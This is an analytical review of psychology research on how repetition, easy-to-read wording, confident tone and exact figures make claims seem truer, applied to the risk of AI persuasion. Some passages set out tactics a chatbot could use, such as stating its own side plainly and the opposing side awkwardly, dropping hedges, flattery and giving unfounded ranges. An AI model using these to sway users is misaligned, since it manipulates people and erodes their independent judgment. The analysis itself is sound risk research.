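Most people, but not all, rate statements as more true when they are repeated. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, 85% of participants gave repeated statements higher average truth ratings over the whole month. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, examined 38,904 judgments by 1,105 people and found a minority who reliably rated repeated statements as less true. An optimiser that could identify this minority would do better to repeat claims only to other people.

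It is also unclear whether a higher rating means a new belief. Someone who knows nothing about Malaysian law might mark a familiar claim as "probably true" because she has to mark something, and never think of it again. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes two explanations of the effect. One is that people come to believe whatever they have entertained, and the other is that they base their rating on how easy the claim feels to process at that moment. The paper concludes that incidental exposure can induce beliefs, which would mean the effect isn't only a product of how people fill in rating scales. Even so, coming to believe an isolated fact is a much smaller shift than changing one's mind about a policy.

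### Legible print, concrete wording and rhyme

Well-written prose has to make a statement easy to process on first reading, so the closest evidence comes from experiments that change how a statement looks or sounds.

The best-known of these studies changed the colour of the print. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in colours that were easy to read (strong blue and red) and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones slightly more often.

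Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put that effect at d = 0.13. At that size, a statement in an easy-to-read colour would get a higher rating than one in a harder-to-read colour about 54% of the time. Effects in other contrast experiments they list range from 0.12 to 1.65. The experiments changed colour in much the same way, so this wide range suggests that the effect depends heavily on experimental details, or that some of the results are flukes.

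More recent evidence favours the low end. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments with high-contrast and low-contrast statements. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast did make reading easier, but it did not change their truth ratings. After pooling their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

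This result separates ease of processing from belief, so evidence that people read a chatbot's answer faster, or find it clearer, would not show that they believe it more.

Colour contrast might affect belief less than repetition does simply because it makes less difference to how easy a statement feels. Some psychologists have instead concluded that ease of grasping meaning matters more than ease of making out letters, but a reviewer of Ye and colleagues' paper objected to this inference in the published *Peer Review File*. A fair comparison would need a change in colour and a repetition that made statements feel equally easy.

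#### Can people learn to distrust ease?

Silva and colleagues tested whether people could learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. They gave 45 students 60 simple statements to judge, such as "A guitar is a string instrument", and told them after each answer whether it was right. For one group, the false statements were always in strong colours and the true ones in pale colours. For the other, the false statements were always ones the students had already read, and the true ones were new. Both groups then judged harder statements without feedback.

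Silva and colleagues found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between contrast and truth. In an earlier experiment, colour training had led people to rate pale statements as truer. In a second experiment, which varied colour and repetition together, people who had learned to distrust strong colours did not go on to distrust repeated statements.

This partly supports the valid-cue view. People can unlearn a cue quickly if they get immediate feedback on dozens of answers, but they may learn to distrust only the particular form of ease that misled them. Silva and colleagues suggest that repetition is harder to unlearn because a lifetime of hearing true statements more often than false ones has reinforced it. A chatbot user who has learned to distrust one kind of polish might therefore still be swayed by claims he has heard before.

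#### Concrete wording

Concrete wording is closer to the ways chatbot replies differ from one another. "Passengers in Eastmere wait less for a bus" is more concrete than "Eastmere is characterised by reduced waiting times" because it describes people doing something rather than a property of the town. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people rated trivia as truer when it was worded concretely (dz = 0.48).

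The measure dz divides the average within-person difference by the spread of those differences, and is often larger than d. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, the same difference in ratings gives a d of about 0.20 and a dz of about 0.34. The original dz of 0.48 for concrete wording therefore probably corresponds to a smaller d.

The effect was also much smaller when Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated the experiment twice in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal approved the plan before anyone collected data. They found dz values of 0.08 and 0.11, roughly a fifth of the original. An effect of that size might be real, but an optimiser would need very many conversations to distinguish it from noise.

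Suppose an optimiser shows each person one of two versions, and the true difference between them is d = 0.08. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, it would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² people per version, or roughly 2,450. For the corrected effect of repetition, d = 0.37, it would need about 115 per version. A company with millions of users could run the larger test in a day, but a laboratory with a few hundred paid participants would usually miss a difference of 0.08.

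#### Rhyme

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave people unfamiliar sayings in rhyming and non-rhyming versions that had the same meaning. People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the experimenters told them to judge the claim separately from its poetic quality. This fits the idea that people discount ease of processing once they see that it has an irrelevant cause. It also limits how much rhyme could help an AI persuade people, since they would notice if a chatbot answered ordinary questions in rhyme.

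### Why it matters what else people have just read

In most of these experiments, each person sees easy and hard statements side by side. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that this contrast is a large part of why the effects appear. They say people respond mainly to ease that differs from what came before or from what they expected, because a change in ease is easier to notice than a constant level and more likely to mean that something in the situation has changed.

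In one experiment, people read strings of letters aloud and said which ones they had seen earlier. They were more likely to say wrongly that they had seen a string such as "phrawg" than an ordinary word, even though the ordinary word was easier to process. "Phrawg" looks like nonsense but sounds like "frog", so it was easier to process than people expected.

The same seems to be true of repetition. Wänke and Hansen describe an experiment in which people rated repeated statements as truer the second time only when the second list also contained new ones. The 2010 meta-analysis is consistent with this. The gap between repeated and new statements in one list was about 0.50, but the gap between people's first and second ratings of the same statement was about 0.39. If repetition only made statements seem truer, the two gaps should be about equal. The larger gap suggests that new statements lose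 some credibility when they appear alongside familiar ones.

Photographs give a similar result. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman and colleagues (2015) showed people trivia claims alongside photos that gave no evidence for them. The photos raised truth ratings when each person saw some claims with photos and some without, but not when one group saw only claims with photos and another saw only claims without.

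One of Wänke and Hansen's examples measures attitudes instead of rated truth. They asked people to think of either two arguments about allowing voting over the internet, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. People who thought of two arguments in favour ended up supporting internet voting more than people who thought of eight, but only when the task was easier or harder than earlier tasks had led them to expect.

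The evidence for this account has weak points. Wänke and Hansen relied partly on an experiment in which colour contrast affected rated truth only when it differed from the contrast of the preceding statements. Aktepe and Heck tried to reproduce this result and found no effect of contrast, whether or not it differed. For repetition, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 when each person saw both repeated and new statements, and 0.17 when different people saw each kind. But the second figure comes from only five effects and has a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is compatible with no effect and with one larger than 0.38.

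#### What this means for an AI whose every sentence is fluent

If the account is right, uniform polish should gain a chatbot little, but ease might still help in a few situations:

- The user may have just read something harder, such as the council's own report on the Eastmere bus lanes, so the chatbot's version seems easy by comparison.
- The user may expect the subject to be difficult. A clear explanation of pension tax could feel surprisingly easy, although that surprise should wear off as people get used to clear explanations from chatbots.
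- The chatbot may create the contrast itself, by putting its own side's claims plainly and the other side's in long, awkward sentences.

The last possibility is the most worrying, because someone checking each sentence for accuracy might find nothing wrong. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving people summaries of both sides of an issue, keeping the facts the same but making one side easier to read, and measuring whether opinions moved towards that side. A second group could read summaries in which both sides were equally easy to read, to show whether the difference between the sides mattered more than the overall ease of reading.

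On this account, what an optimiser could learn about fluency also depends on how its data are collected. If it tests persuasion by sending each person one version of a message, it compares people who saw only fluent text with people who saw only less fluent text, which is the design in which photos had no effect. In preference training, raters often compare two replies side by side, so a difference in ease of processing would be much more noticeable. A model could therefore learn to write smoothly because smooth replies win comparisons, even if smoothness did little to change the beliefs of a user who saw only one reply.

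### Whether knowledge comes first

Ease of processing would be a much more powerful tool if it could make people accept claims they know to be false. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that people rated repeated statements as truer even when they knew the statements were false. They compared two models of how this might happen.

On the knowledge-first model, a person begins by searching her memory. If she finds the answer she gives it, and only if she finds nothing does ease affect her judgment. On the ease-first model, a statement that feels easy gets the answer "true" straight away, and she searches her memory only if it doesn't feel easy. Let *K* be the chance that she retrieves the answer, *F* the chance that ease decides the matter, and *G* the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that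 she calls a false statement true is then:

knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3 and that *G* is 0.5. Setting *K* at 0.9 for a well-known fact and 0.1 for an obscure one gives these chances of accepting a falsehood:

| | Knowledge first, new | Knowledge first, repeated | Ease first, new | Ease first, repeated |
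|---|---|---|---|---|
| She probably knows the answer | 5.5% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| She probably doesn't know it | 49.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 61.5% |

The two models' predictions barely differ for obscure claims but differ greatly for well-known facts, where repetition adds 1 percentage point if knowledge comes first and 19 if ease comes first. According to Heck and Schmidt, if knowledge comes first, repetition makes people readier to say "true" only where they lack knowledge. If ease comes first, repetition also makes them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

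Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They point out that the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine, and that it assumed people find it equally easy to confirm a truth and to reject a falsehood. Rejecting a falsehood probably takes an extra step, because a person has to retrieve the right answer and then notice the conflict. When Shechter and Klauer allowed for this and reanalysed seven existing data sets, neither model fitted clearly better.

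They also question how well people knew the "known" falsehoods in the original work, because a false statement could qualify if only 60% of people in a preliminary test had answered correctly. So they ran a new experiment with 198 people and added obviously absurd falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on absurd ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

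The second experiment is harder to interpret. Before each statement, 126 German students read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one. One helpful hint, "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", came before a claim about which aircraft has no engine. Helpful hints made students far better at telling true statements from false ones, but they did not reduce the effect of repetition. The repetition effect was also larger for true statements than for false ones, the opposite of what both models predict. The knowledge-first model did not fit the data well, though it fitted better than its rival.

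Together, the two experiments make it more likely that knowledge comes first, but they don't show that it protects people completely. In the first experiment, repetition made even absurd claims slightly more believable. After five encounters, people can rate a claim such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" as slightly less false than they otherwise would, but still place it on the false side of the scale.

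For AI persuasion, the dispute matters most where people have firm knowledge. An Eastmere resident who takes the bus every morning knows roughly how long she waits, so the knowledge-first model predicts that a chatbot repeatedly telling her waits had doubled would have little effect. She probably doesn't know how the bus lanes affected shop takings or air quality, and for claims about those, both models predict that ease of processing would influence her about equally.

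## Whether a confident tone persuades, and whether it survives being wrong

Confident speakers often have a large advantage over hesitant ones, but its size depends on whether listeners can find out who was right. When people can see an adviser's mistakes at no cost, they judge the adviser mainly on accuracy, and a confident mistake damages the adviser's reputation more than a hesitant one. When checking is impossible or costs something, they tend to follow the confident adviser whether the advice is good or bad. Nearly all of the experiments measure reliance on advice or ratings of the adviser, so they are weaker evidence about whether a confident tone changes anyone's opinion on a question such as immigration.

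### Confident advisers and confident partners

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students compared two financial advisers' forecasts for 24 stocks. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, yet two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. The confidence heuristic led them to see a difference in knowledge that the advisers' records didn't support.

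The preference for confident advisers is partly reasonable, because extreme probabilities separate the options more sharply. An investor choosing between two stocks gets more help from forecasts of 90% and 20% than from 60% and 45%. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) mentions this as a possible explanation. However, students who enjoy demanding thought appeared to like the overconfident adviser more, whereas the easy-route view implies that they should be harder to impress.

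Choosing a fictional adviser has no real consequences, so Pulford and colleagues had pairs of students make decisions for money. In the first of three experiments, each partner had a computer-made likeness of a suspect and the same nine photographs. One partner's likeness strongly resembled one of the faces and the other's resembled none of them, but neither partner could see the other's likeness. They talked for up to two minutes and then each chose a face. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. The other two experiments used an easier task, in which partners said which of two shapes was closer in size to a third.

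| Experiment | People | Both chose the answer that the strong evidence favoured | Both chose another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes | 82 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, face to face or by typed chat | 78 | 85% | 10% |

The percentages for faces and shapes are hard to compare, because partners choosing between two shapes often agree by chance. Pulford and colleagues had first tested the materials on people working alone. If partners had chosen independently at the rates found in that test, both would have picked the favoured answer on about 5% of trials with faces (0.73 × 0.07) and 48% with shapes (0.905 × 0.53). Talking therefore raised agreement on the favoured answer by about 56 percentage points with faces and 38 with shapes.

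These large effects come from having better evidence, since Pulford and colleagues did not tell anyone to sound confident. Partners with strong evidence reported more confidence (70 against 57 out of 100 with faces, and 84 against 68 in the first shapes experiment), and this decided some conversations. One student put his certainty at "near 75 to 80", and his partner gave way because that was a lot higher than her own. But partners with good evidence could also describe what they saw, and with faces they spent much of their time discussing ears and eyebrows. The payments gave people another reason to agree, because a student with no idea of the answer earned more by going along with her partner than by holding out. The experiments therefore show that people relied on a better-informed partner, but not necessarily that they believed what the partner said.

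The third experiment is the most relevant to chatbots. Some pairs sat opposite each other, while others typed messages from separate rooms, and Pulford and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the better-informed partner prevailed. The effect therefore doesn't need a steady voice or eye contact. But the typed conversations were very short, and partners rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, they proposed an answer first on 73% of trials when their evidence was strong and 27% when it was weak. Those who proposed first more often also prevailed more often (r of about 0.4), even with weak evidence.

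Among people, a quick answer is a fair sign of knowledge, because those who know little tend to wait before answering. A chatbot replies within seconds whether or not it knows the answer, so its speed is no sign of knowledge, though that speed might still influence the user.

Pulford and colleagues also found that people who described themselves as more dominant and less open to experience prevailed more often when their evidence was weak. This is the closest their experiments come to testing a confident manner without knowledge behind it. They tested many personality traits and most made no difference, so this result could be due to chance.

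They chose faces and shapes because they expected confidence to matter most when reasons are hard to put into words. If an answer can be proved, someone who can show why it is right may persuade others without sounding sure. A chatbot arguing about bus lanes can always offer reasons, so its tone may matter less than a partner's tone did when pairs compared the sizes of shapes.

### What a mistake costs a confident speaker

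In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested what happens when a confident speaker turns out to be wrong. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript of a trial for a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half the transcripts, the witness also made a mistake, putting the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did.

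Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the witness had not made the mistake, but less credible when the witness had. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident one who had not. Only about 12 students read each version, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the other experiment had a similar result. In it, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they believed the uncertain one more.

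Listeners who simply trusted confidence would not have switched. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from further experiments with accident witnesses that people assume confidence is a reliable cue until they see how well it matches the speaker's accuracy, and then judge by the match. To do this, listeners have to remember how sure the speaker was each time, as well as count errors. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments in which children aged five and six used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only adults gave less credibility to speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

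The witness experiments made the error easy to see. Sah and colleagues suspected this was why the results differed from those with the stock advisers, where comparing confidence with accuracy took more effort. To test this, they had 184 people, mostly students, estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, participants saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. They knew that the adviser had seen a full-length photograph, and accurate estimates earned them tickets in a $100 lottery.

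Each participant had one of four advisers, who was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs and stated an average confidence of either 95% or 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five. The average credibility rating was higher for the more confident adviser when both were right (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when both were wrong (2.23 against 2.84).

On the last five photographs, when all the advisers gave correct estimates and stated no confidence, participants gave a weight of 0.84 to the advice of those who had been accurate earlier and 0.54 to the advice of those who hadn't. The advisers' earlier confidence made no detectable difference. Confident mistakes had damaged an adviser's credibility more than hesitant ones, but they didn't detectably differ in their effect on how far people followed the advice. Measuring only credibility would have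 exaggerated the penalty for overconfidence.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could check whether the adviser had been right. Some were told after every photograph, some were never told, and others had to give up one lottery ticket to find out. Participants could earn at most two tickets from a photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight given to a confident adviser | Weight given to a hesitant adviser |
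|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For the price of a ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap with free feedback was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback it was 33 points, about twice the 16-point gap that Bailey and colleagues found between advisers whose descriptions suggested high and low quality. Participants without feedback could not see accuracy, so it made no difference.

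Participants who had to pay for feedback were also less likely to check the confident adviser. About him, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% for the hesitant adviser. On average, they bought it 0.63 times out of five for the confident adviser and 1.58 times for the hesitant one, or on about 13% and 32% of opportunities. If an adviser were wrong 40% of the time and people checked at those rates whatever he told them, they would first catch a confident adviser in an error at about the 20th answer on average (1 / (0.126 × 0.4)), and a hesitant one at about the 8th.

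This is a problem for the valid-cue view because people can discount a misleading cue only if they check, and confidence makes them check less. Checking a chatbot's answer takes a few minutes of searching, so most users are in much the same position as the participants who had to pay.

However, Sah and colleagues varied the percentage of confidence that advisers stated, not their tone. An adviser who is 95% sure that a man weighs between 160 and 169 pounds has made a stronger claim than one who is 30% sure, so a listener who believes both should give the first adviser more weight. The experiment shows how people respond to stated confidence when they can't tell whether it is warranted, but not whether an assured tone would have the same effect if the claim stayed the same.

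### Whether people dislike uncertainty itself

If people simply disliked uncertainty, a well-calibrated chatbot would always lose to an overconfident one. The psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether they do in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. The studies separated the effect of an adviser sounding unsure from the effect of advice that allows for more than one outcome. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), one adviser might say flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, another might begin with "I am not sure, but I think", and a third might give the Cubs a 57% chance.

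People rated an adviser who was "not sure" as worse, but they rated one who gave a percentage at least as highly as one who made a flat prediction. Advisers who gave a range of outcomes or said one team was "more likely" to win did equally well. The one exception was "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

A plausible reason is that an adviser who says "I am not sure" is describing her own knowledge, which suggests that someone else might know better. If she gives a 57% chance instead, she still sounds as if she knows her subject, because she is describing a game that really is uncertain.

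Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …?*, then measured whether people followed uncertain advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In most of the studies, American sports fans predicted a figure such as the total points in a football game, saw a statistical model's best guess, and chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's. Some saw only the best guess, for example 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

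In the ten sports studies, the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. There was an increase in nine of the ten studies, but it was statistically significant in only five. The effect is small, but a general dislike of uncertainty would have made people less likely to follow the advice. The effect may be partly due to the information in the range, because a fan who has guessed 70 points learns that his guess is well outside it.

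Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for facts about the present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read only that 1,484,000 people were out of work. A second group also read that the number could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

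| Compared with the bare figure | Fall in trust in the number (d) | Fall in trust in the report's writers (d) |
|---|---|---|
| With a numerical range | 0.17, not significant | None |
| With a verbal hedge | 0.75 | 0.28 |

A follow-up experiment suggests that the form of the hedge mattered more than its size. Readers' trust changed little when van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range or replaced "somewhat" with "a lot". This makes it less likely that readers preferred the range because it put the figure within about 5% of the truth, while "somewhat" gave no indication of how large the error might be. The fall in trust in the writers did not reappear in the follow-up.

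In a larger experiment, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities had either a positive effect or none, while reports of disagreement among experts had negative effects.

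An AI persuader therefore doesn't have to claim certainty to benefit from a confident manner. It could tell an Eastmere resident that bus waits have fallen by 15% to 24%, in the tone of someone who has seen the timings. If it has seen them, giving a range makes the claim more honest and little or no less persuasive. If it hasn't, the range is as baseless as a single figure would be, but may make the claim more believable.

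### When a chatbot is consistently wrong

The calibration experiments used witnesses in transcripts and advisers who gave one number at a time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked whether people adjust to the accuracy of a chatbot that can argue back. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the early conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant.

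When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive without feedback, so the difference between those last two figures doesn't show that false arguments work better.

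Trust in the model also started high and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. This fits MacCoun and colleagues' idea that people presume a source is reliable until they have evidence about it. The presumption was stronger for AI than for other people. In a fourth experiment, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Jones and colleagues varied the model's accuracy, not its tone, so their results can't show how much of its influence came from sounding sure. If the model sounded equally sure when arguing for right and wrong answers, as language models often do because of how developers train them, its tone couldn't help participants tell the two apart. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line message giving the model's answer, which could have been because of the arguments, the manner or the chance to reply to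 objections. In the transcripts, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

People also knew little that could help them resist false answers to these questions. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% right, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. Models arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. Someone might resist a false claim about her own bus route much better than participants resisted false claims about physics.

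People who enjoy demanding thought resisted persuasion best. But among the students who judged the stock advisers, a similar group appeared to favour the overconfident one. Both findings could be true, because comparing two advisers' forecasts is a different task from defending one's own answer against an argument. Still, it is unsafe to assume that thoughtful people ignore confidence.

### Confident and hedged answers from AI

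Experiments that vary how an AI expresses its certainty are closer to the question of tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
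| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The 92-point gap is much larger than the effects of fluency, but much of it is a reasonable response to what the phrases mean. Someone who hears "I'm not sure, maybe it's" has good reason to look for the answer elsewhere. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase, so small differences between phrases may be noise.

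Strong hedges also reduce reliance more than declarations of certainty increase it. "I would answer it's" contains no strong sign of confidence or doubt, and 68% of people relied on it. A declaration of certainty adds 28 points to that figure, while a strong hedge takes away 64. An optimiser could therefore gain a lot by removing hedges from a model that hedges heavily, but much less by adding declarations of certainty to one that already gives plain, unhedged answers. This supports the evidence view's premise that more polish is of little use to a model that already sounds sure, at least for reliance on factual answers.

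Small changes in grammar may also affect credibility. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) states its conclusion in its title. If this conclusion holds for chatbots, the impersonal style common in reference works could be more convincing than a first-person assurance, even though it sounds less emphatic.

A longer explanation can make users more confident in a model's answer without claiming certainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), this happened even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Length is a clearer case of a surface cue than "I am certain", because the added words carried no information about whether the answer was right. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, users' confidence came closer to the model's, and users became better at telling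 correct answers from incorrect ones.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty seems to have less effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 when it was low. The gap was similar in the groups given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation. An AI may also be more certain about easier questions, which alone could make people surer of their decisions.

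Showing uncertainty can even increase reliance on an AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty in different parts of a model's answer. Marking individual tokens (words or pieces of words) led people to agree with the AI more, apparently without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. As with the ranges around sports forecasts, a source that admits some doubt may seem more trustworthy. These were visual indicators, though, and a hedge in the text itself might work differently.

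Whether hedging helps users depends on which answers are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but did not make the users more accurate. Hedging every answer gives users no more information than sounding sure of every answer. Wording that varies with the model's internal confidence does give them information, which may be why it helped users tell good answers from bad ones.

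Hedging the answers most likely to be wrong can protect people by making the AI less persuasive. If developers reward a model only for getting people to accept its answers, training will tend to remove the hedges.

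## Whether exact figures make a claim more credible

An exact figure could help a persuader in three ways. It could shift people's own estimates towards it more than a round figure would, make its source seem more confident or better informed, or make the claim itself more believable. Researchers have tested the first effect most. The third matters more for persuasion, but the evidence on it is limited and mixed. It is also unclear whether any of these effects occurs with chatbots, because Zhang and Schwarz found that precision made no detectable difference when people thought a computer program had calculated the figure.

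### The pull on people's own estimates

When people guess a quantity, their guesses tend to move towards a number they have just seen. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found that it is strong overall (g = 0.825).

In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), Janiszewski and Uy told people the retail price of an item, such as a plasma television, and asked them to guess what it had cost the retailer. Guesses stayed closer to the retail price when it was exact ($4,988 or $5,012) than when it was round ($5,000).

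These experiments were small. The first had 43 students in three groups, and the others had between 45 and 149 people, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018). A comparison of two groups of 14 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so when small experiments do find an effect, their estimates of its size tend to be too high. Janiszewski and Uy also analysed 12,581 home sales and found that homes with exact asking prices sold for more, after allowing for the asking price itself. But sellers who set exact prices may differ from other sellers in ways that affect the sale.

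When another team repeated one of the experiments with about 120 people, estimates again stayed closer to an exact price than to a round one. The reported statistics imply a d of about 0.46. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records this as a success. Replication Index disagrees, because the original experiment was designed to test a more specific prediction, which failed.

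By March 2016, researchers had published 49 studies of whether greater precision strengthens an anchor, and all 49 found that it did. Even if the effect is real and each study had a 90% chance of detecting it, the chance that all 49 would detect it is less than 1% (0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.006), so some unsuccessful studies probably went unpublished.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids much of this problem because the researchers registered their plan in advance and collected new data from 1,968 people. Precision was among the features that had little or no effect on anchoring. More extreme anchors did shift estimates more, so a persuader who wants high estimates would probably gain more from a larger number than from a more precise one.

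Experiments on bargaining have found clearer effects. In *Precise offers are potent anchors*, Mason, Lee and colleagues asked 869 people in four experiments to imagine bargaining over goods such as jewellery or a textbook. Their counteroffers stayed closer to an exact opening offer than to a round one, with an effect size (d) of about 0.37 to 0.55.

Mason and colleagues then had 130 pairs negotiate over a car. Sellers' counteroffers averaged $3,197 away from exact opening offers and $4,235 away from round ones (d = 0.57). But the exact opening offers were also higher ($10,679 against $10,055), and final prices did not reliably differ ($12,932 after exact offers and $13,022 after round ones). An exact offer can therefore make the other side seem more accommodating without getting a better deal.

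### What people infer about the source

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people seem more confident when they give precise numbers. The Association for Psychological Science describes a task in which volunteers judged how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions. The volunteers thought people who had answered "20.85 miles" were more confident than people who had answered "21 miles". InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a second task, in which 163 people played a price-guessing game. When they later chose whose advice to take, they preferred audience members who had suggested prices such as $63 to those who had suggested $60.

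In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze (2020) measured how much people relied on advice, rather than which adviser they chose, in a preregistered experiment with 195 people. Reliance tended to rise as the advice became more precise, though not at every step. People who thought the advice was better also relied on it more, which could explain the effect. But Schultze did not vary perceived quality independently, so the experiment can't establish that it was the cause.

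Mason and colleagues found a similar pattern in bargaining. People assumed that someone who made an exact offer knew more about the item's value, and this assumption partly explained their smaller counteroffers.

Precision can also make a speaker less likeable. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, describe earlier work in which people who used exact numbers seemed more intelligent and articulate, but also more pedantic and annoying. Their own experiments compared "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" and "about fifty minutes" in settings ranging from court testimony to getting to know new colleagues. The setting somewhat affected how people judged the speaker. A chatbot presented as a friendly companion might therefore gain less from exact numbers than one presented as an analyst.

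### Whether the claim itself seems truer

The most direct evidence comes from advertising. Schindler and Yalch, in *It Seems Factual, But Is It?*, compared round and exact numbers in product claims. According to Thorsteinson's summary in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic* (2021), people thought a claim that a product was 47% or 53% better than its competitors was more accurate than a claim that it was 50% better. The size of the claimed advantage can't explain this, since one exact figure was lower than 50% and the other higher.

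In a study of health risks, however, round figures seemed more reliable than exact ones, although the exact ones made the risk seem larger (cited in Krull, Boecker and Loschelder, 2021, *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*). Perhaps people doubt that anyone could know a personal health risk so exactly. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* similarly says that precision in a forecast may suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted.

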